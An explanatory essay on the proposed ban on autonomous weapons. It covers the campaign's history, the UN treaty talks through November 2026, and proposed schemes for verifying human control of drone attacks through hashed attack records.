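Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, hoped to build robots that would obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do. He wrote that it was too early to tell whether this would work and that "daunting problems" remained. Altmann answered that military competition could lead states to use such robots before anyone had solved these problems, so states needed an explicit prohibition "at least for the next decades". He also raised the fundamental question of whether to let a machine decide to take a human life.

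The first part of this answer will weaken if machines become able to recognise civilians and surrendering soldiers. The question about human life and the argument about escalation would remain.

### Should states regulate these weapons instead?

The best case for regulation starts with how much the risks vary. A ship's gun that fires at missiles over empty water endangers few civilians, while a drone that hunts for people in a city may endanger thousands. Altmann exempts close-in defence, so he already accepts that some machines may fire without a human decision. He therefore needs a reason for allowing ship defence but not, say, an autonomous torpedo with a modern sensor. A rule that adjusts the required human control to the target, the place and the duration could handle such cases without a list of exceptions, and it might attract states that would never sign a ban.

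By 2020 Sauer had moved some way in this direction, arguing for a binding duty to keep meaningful human control, with the degree depending on the circumstances, rather than for a ban on a category of weapon. Altmann's 2024 position is close to this, since he wrote that humans should exercise control "in a differentiated way".

Many governments and organisations now favour a two-tier approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban those that target people or whose behaviour nobody can predict, and to restrict all others, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report.

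This would protect civilians and soldiers, but it only partly addresses Altmann's main worry. Swarms that fight other swarms attack machines, so the ban on targeting people would not apply to them. The ban on unpredictable weapons might apply, because nobody can test beforehand how two hostile swarms will interact. Negotiators would have to decide whether a weapon must be predictable only by itself or also when it meets an enemy's weapon. The ban would cover the escalation Altmann warns about only under the second reading.

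### How four scholars helped to start a campaign

*Armed military robots* (Altmann, Asaro and colleagues, 2013) describes how the advocacy began. Altmann, Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow had read each other's papers, and in September 2009 they met in Sheffield, with one joining online. They founded ICRAC and called on governments to start discussing arms control for military robots. In their mission statement, they proposed a ban on autonomous weapons, limits on the range and weapons of remotely operated ones, and bans on nuclear-armed robots and robotic space weapons.

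A year later, a majority of participants at an ICRAC workshop in Berlin endorsed a more detailed statement, and 21 people signed it. Under its proposals, remotely operated weapons would stay but be subject to limits. Altmann helped draft the statement and signed it, although he still favoured banning all armed uncrewed vehicles.

Other organisations then turned the idea into an international campaign. Human Rights Watch approached ICRAC in February 2012, and in October the two agreed with several other groups to form a coalition for a treaty. Human Rights Watch published a report against killer robots that November. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was formally launched at the British Parliament on 23 April 2013. Altmann co-founded ICRAC and supplied much of the arms-control analysis, while organisations with experience of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions did much of the campaigning.

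### Twelve years of talks

States took up autonomous weapons in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, such as one on blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2013 they agreed to hold informal expert meetings, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. A formal group of governmental experts followed in 2017. By then 19 governments had called for a ban.

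The group produced non-binding guidelines in 2019, which Altmann dismisses as too weak to limit the dangers. At the next review conference, in 2021, states agreed only on another ten days of meetings, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails*. In 2023 they told the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (official wording quoted by the UN disarmament office, UNODA 2025).

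The experts agreed on those elements on 4 September 2026. Under them, states should keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, duration and area of operation, and be able to switch them off where feasible. They should also guard against operators trusting the machine too much. The list is closer to Krishnan's restrictions than to Altmann's prohibition. The ICRC complained that the group had merely confirmed general principles of humanitarian law, and that the text no longer included a ban on unpredictable weapons despite wide support for one.

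### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with these elements. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a new protocol in three sessions during 2027. The United States argued for a non-binding text, which states could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

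| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Under the decision, the experts are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (quoted in Løvold 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). Russia had rejected the word "negotiate". The experts will also recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. That recommendation requires consensus too, so Russia or the United States can block it in 2028.

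The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both have a point, since the experts have moved from listing elements to writing a text, but no state has promised to be bound by it.

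Support for a treaty was broad. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge CCW members to begin negotiating an instrument, though some of the 163 may want something much weaker than a ban. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

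The conference's final document names no objectors, and accounts of their roles differ. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, says that diplomats accused Russia of deliberate delay while American delegates looked for a compromise. It lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, although it also says that European and NATO states were willing to accept a new protocol and that China and Iran expressed support or willingness.

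States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. This would avoid the Russian veto, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined. It could still help protect civilians, because a treaty can also put pressure on states outside it. It would do much less for crisis stability, which depends on the powers least likely to join.

### Is a ban still preventive?

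Brazil's delegate told the conference that autonomous weapons "are already in use". According to Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, supporters of a treaty point to Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. These claims cover several kinds of technology, which Altmann's rule would treat differently from one another.

Many drones in Ukraine can steer themselves through the last part of an attack after an operator has chosen the target, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. The rule would allow these drones because a human has decided on the attack. The experts' description of autonomous weapons also excludes cases in which a person determines the specific target and the time of attack.

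In Gaza and Iran, Israeli and American forces have used AI to find and propose targets, and people have formally approved the strikes. The US military reportedly aims for 1,000 such decisions an hour. One officer making them all would have 3.6 seconds per decision, while a hundred officers sharing them would have six minutes. Whether such approval is meaningful human control depends on how many people make the decisions and what they can check.

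Altmann most wants to stop weapons that search an area and choose their own targets. He wrote in 2024 that they did not yet exist, but that early models may have been used in Libya in 2020 and Ukraine in 2023. His claim that they did not yet exist is too strong, because Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at enemy radars without a human approving the target. The Harpy might qualify for his old exemption, because it existed in 2000 and recognises only a simple signal. The exemption would not cover a newer drone that used a camera to hunt for vehicles or people.

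A ban in 2026 would therefore come too late to keep autonomous attacks off the battlefield entirely. It could still be preventive for large opposing swarms that fire at machine speed, the weapons on which Altmann bases his argument about escalation. None of the reported uses involved such swarms. He warned in 2024 that the opportunity might close within a few years, and the experts' next report is not due until 2028.

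## How could anyone check that a ban is being obeyed?

A remotely operated drone that obeys Altmann's ban may look identical to an autonomous one that breaks it, because the difference lies in the software. Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017 that this difference might be just a checkbox on a screen. They thought that no state would let others inspect its weapons' software, and that a state that did could change the software back within minutes.

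Krishnan had already made this objection in 2009. He thought a ban would fail partly because inspectors would need access to a robot's control software and memory, which states would find too intrusive. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence also opposed a ban, and *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its final report, calls arms control for such weapons "currently technically unverifiable". But the commission asked the US Defense and Energy departments to develop the missing verification technology.

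Altmann takes the objection seriously, because a state that suspects others of secretly keeping forbidden weapons has a reason to keep some itself. His first choice, a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles, would have been much easier to check, because inspectors could have looked for guns, bomb bays and mounting points under the wings, much as they did under the CFE Treaty.

### Checking the attack instead of the weapon

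Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for ICRAC, proposed a way round the problem. A state wouldn't have to prove that its weapons cannot attack autonomously. It would have to prove, after an attack, that a human had controlled it. Altmann restated the scheme in 2024 with few changes:

1. The control console records the video and other data that the operator saw, the commands, the identities of the operator and the responsible commander, and a camera view of the operator's hands on the controls.
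2. The weapon records each shot or missile launch and its time.
3. The state keeps both full records in its own "black boxes".
4. A separate device at the console computes a hash of the console record, a short code that changes if any part of the record changes. It stores the hash with the time of the fire command. Gubrud and Altmann call this device a "glass box", because its hardware and software would be public, and call the hash and time stamp together a "use of force identifier".
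5. Right after the attack, the console sends this identifier to a second glass box on the weapon, which stores it with the firing time and a hash of the weapon's own data.
6. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically download the codes from both boxes, or receive them through a secure channel.
7. Months later, when the record no longer matters to the fighting, the organisation asks for the original and computes the hash again.

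A thief who stole the organisation's database couldn't rebuild the video from its hash, but the time stamps would show when each console had ordered attacks. Gubrud and Altmann are therefore slightly too optimistic when they write that the thief would get only gibberish. They also want states to be able to reveal only selected details of an attack. A single hash matches only the complete record, so the box would have to hash the video, commands and identities separately.

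An invented example shows how the checks work. An operator uses a re-usable drone to fire a missile at a truck:

| Time | Event | Where the evidence goes |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:42.0 | Operator marks the truck on the screen | Console record |
| 14:03:51.2 | Operator gives the fire command | Console record and console glass box |
| 14:03:51.9 | Drone launches the missile | Weapon record and weapon glass box |
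| 14:03:54.0 | Console glass box computes the hash, 7c1e… | Console glass box |
| 14:03:54.7 | Identifier reaches the drone | Weapon glass box |

Eight months later the organisation requests the console record. If its hash is still 7c1e…, nobody has changed the record since the box sealed it. If somebody has cut a bystander out of the video, the hash will be completely different. Inspectors would then know that the record had changed, but not how, and a damaged disk would also change the hash.

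If the drone's box records a launch but no identifier from a console, either nobody gave a command or the radio link failed before the identifier arrived. An identifier in the console's box, stamped 14:03:51.2, would suggest that the link failed. If neither box held an identifier, inspectors would have good reason to suspect an autonomous attack.

A third check is whether the command came before the launch. A console stamp of 14:03:52.6 would put the command 0.7 seconds after the launch, so the command could not have caused it. This check requires accurate clocks. Two clocks that drift apart by one part in a million will differ by 0.7 seconds after about eight days, which is enough to make a lawful attack look illegal or to hide a violation.

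In his other 2013 work on the ban, Altmann proposed instead that states record all sensor, communication and control data around each attack and give the data itself to the Red Cross shortly afterwards. He credited the idea to Peter Asaro, and thought states might accept it because the Red Cross is neutral and already visits prisoners of war. This is simpler than the scheme with hashes, but it would give outsiders sensitive material during the war. The Red Cross might also lose some of its access to prisoners if governments began to see it as a weapons inspectorate. The scheme with hashes avoids both problems, but it would need a new organisation and a lot of new equipment.

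### An honest record, or a staged one?

A matching hash does not show that the record was genuine when the box sealed it. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and aim only to make the evidence hard to forge. Sealing the record quickly helps, because a cheating state would need a false one ready within seconds, but a program that fed generated video into the recorder could meet that deadline. Altmann and Sauer suggested that a blockchain, a database designed to resist tampering, might improve the scheme, but it too protects only data that has already been entered.

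*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Oxford, describes a simpler way to get around limits on what a weapon's own computer may do, which is to have a second computer elsewhere send the signal to fire. Under Altmann's scheme, the drone would then hold a correctly timed identifier even though no human had decided to fire. Only the video of the operator's hands could expose the evasion. The method has a military drawback, since the drone must stay in contact with the distant computer.

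A state could also leave an attack out of the records. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reports a test on civilian software in which experimenters inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into a log that a program kept about itself. Hashes linking the entries exposed none of them, while a log kept outside the program exposed all 28. In Altmann's scheme, the glass box on the weapon is the closest thing to an outside log, provided that it senses launches itself. The 2013 paper doesn't specify whether it would do so or rely on a signal from the weapon. That choice matters more than the hashing, because a box that relies on the weapon's signal will miss any shot the weapon doesn't report.

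Even if the record is complete and accurate, the operator may have pressed the button without thinking. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to be able to tell fighters from civilians without relying on the machine's target recognition, and to hold fire otherwise. Video can show what was on the screen and how long the operator looked at it, but not whether the operator understood it. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on military software, describes meaningful human control as "not yet a validated interface" and schedules studies with real operators for 2029–2030.

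A record that a person approved an attack may not show that they judged it independently. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) attributes the missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 to outdated data in an AI targeting system and to people who deferred to it. The cause is disputed, but if this account is right, a perfect record would still show an authorised person approving the attack.

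The scheme is more useful against operators who approve too many targets. Inspectors collect the codes console by console, so without opening any record, they could see that one console had sent twenty fire commands in a minute. Altmann lists two similar warning signs: reactions too fast for a human, and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than the state could plausibly have operators for. The treaty would still have to define how many approvals are too many.

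### Weapons that leave no usable codes

States would have to register every remotely operated weapon and fit it with a glass box, so the obvious way to cheat is to keep some weapons off the register. Gubrud and Altmann reply that a militarily important autonomous force would need large development and testing programmes, which would be hard to hide. Their argument is convincing for combat jets but much less so for small drones built from civilian parts.

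On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, according to *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the drone's small Nvidia computer isn't sold in Russia but is available from resellers. Investigators had no register or glass box to help identify the weapon. They examined the wreckage, and *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they found the object-recognition software unencrypted and still readable.

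Physical evidence can survive an attack, but a manufacturer can encrypt the software in later weapons. Target-recognition software also doesn't prove by itself that no human approved the attack. And this evidence came from the country under attack, so the attacker could easily dismiss it. Findings from a treaty organisation with its own experts would be harder to dismiss.

Weapons that blow up on their targets are a particular problem for the scheme because the glass box is destroyed too. Altmann would have such a weapon send its data to the control station just before the attack, and the station would compute and store both codes. Inspectors would then lose the comparison between two separate devices, one of the scheme's main strengths. Altmann admits that the rules for these weapons still need work, which is a large gap given how common one-way drones have become. He expects the extra cost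 to be negligible compared with the price of the weapons, which is plausible for a large drone but doubtful for one that costs a few hundred dollars.

Jamming creates a similar difficulty. If a drone loses contact while completing an attack that its operator ordered, the identifier sent afterwards will never arrive. In a heavily jammed war, attacks that obeyed the ban would therefore constantly produce missing identifiers, and violations could go unnoticed among them. One remedy would be to send a code with the fire command, so that the drone had evidence of the command before it lost contact. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable would avoid the problem.

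### Would a cheating state expect to be caught?

Under the 2013 proposal, the organisation would request records only when it had evidence of a violation. Gubrud (2014) added the possibility of routine random checks in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, a post written with Altmann. If inspectors examined a random 1% of all recorded attacks, and a state had hidden 10 autonomous attacks among them, the chance of picking at least one would be 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. With 100 hidden attacks it would be 63%. The inspectors would still have to recognise the record as false, and they couldn't pick an attack that nobody had recorded.

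Random checks also have a political advantage, because no government has to make an accusation to trigger one. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, observes that states have tended not to demand special inspections of a violator backed by a great power.

The 2014 post concludes that no state would find the "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits" of cheating worth the risk. This is hard to reconcile with Altmann's own view that speed is a great advantage in battle. If he is right about speed, some states will accept a considerable risk of exposure.

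Altmann therefore wants other measures to supplement the scheme. States would exchange photographs and sizes of their remotely operated weapons, accept inspections of bases and let observers attend manoeuvres. The treaty organisation would ideally do this work itself, as its counterpart for chemical weapons does. It would also collect witness accounts and search the internet for signs of violations.

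These measures matter most before a war, when there may be no attack to investigate. A state could keep its drones under human control for years, then switch them to autonomous operation in a crisis, and its opponent would get proof months later. Observers at manoeuvres might notice that a force trains for autonomous attack, but they couldn't tell which mode it was using on a given day. Gubrud and Altmann partly recognised this in 2013, when they called their measures sufficient for weapons aimed at personnel and "nonstrategic" targets but said that strategic concerns might need stronger ones.

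### What exists so far

There is no public sign that anyone has built or tested the complete system. The 2013 paper offered "initial thinking". In 2024 Altmann said the system still needed development, testing and a systematic study of cheating, and that how to include automatic close-in defences remained an open question. He suggested starting with simulations, then running hardware tests with governments, following the example of joint projects such as the United Kingdom–Norway Initiative on checking nuclear disarmament.

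Some parts of a verification system are already in ordinary use. Armed forces record their remotely controlled attacks, and *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) points to public logs, such as those for website security certificates, that use linked hashes to expose tampering. But nobody has shown that the parts would work together in combat, on a cheap drone whose owner wants to cheat.

In recent research, Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" even after five years of serious effort. They expect rules on computation in data centres, which can't be verified today, to become verifiable in the same period. A data centre stays in one place and can hold monitoring equipment, whereas a weapon moves, and inspecting it may reveal military secrets.

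They consider ways to check the weapon itself. A state could show a neutral inspector that the on-board AI has no access to the trigger. *AI Verification*, an earlier report from Georgetown University's CSET, takes a similar approach. But the owner could change the hardware after the inspection. The state could also show that the on-board computer is too weak for full autonomy, though the Zaporizhzhia drone suggests that a small commercial module may be enough. Altmann's scheme requires states to reveal less than either check does, which makes it easier to accept but leaves more room for deception.

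Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss security processors built into AI chips. These might one day let states prove that their drones require a human decision, or even stop a drone from firing without one. Such a chip would address the crisis problem, because it would work before an attack. Aarne and Petrie call the idea "still quite speculative" and ask how to keep an army from swapping the chip for an unrestricted one when war comes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that might prevent their owner from deleting or withholding a record. This would help with omissions, but the paper deals with large-scale AI development and deployment rather than drones.

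States do sign treaties that nobody can verify. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures. But states had little to gain from cheating on either.

Altmann suggests that states could begin before any treaty exists by letting a trusted intermediary hold the hashes of their attack records and confirm on request that a recording is genuine. He regards a lack of political will as the main obstacle, and says that governments have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext. The US Senate rejected the comprehensive nuclear test ban in 1999 after a debate in which verification was a major issue. The US National Academies studied the technical questions in reports published in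 2002 and 2012, but the United States has still not ratified the treaty.
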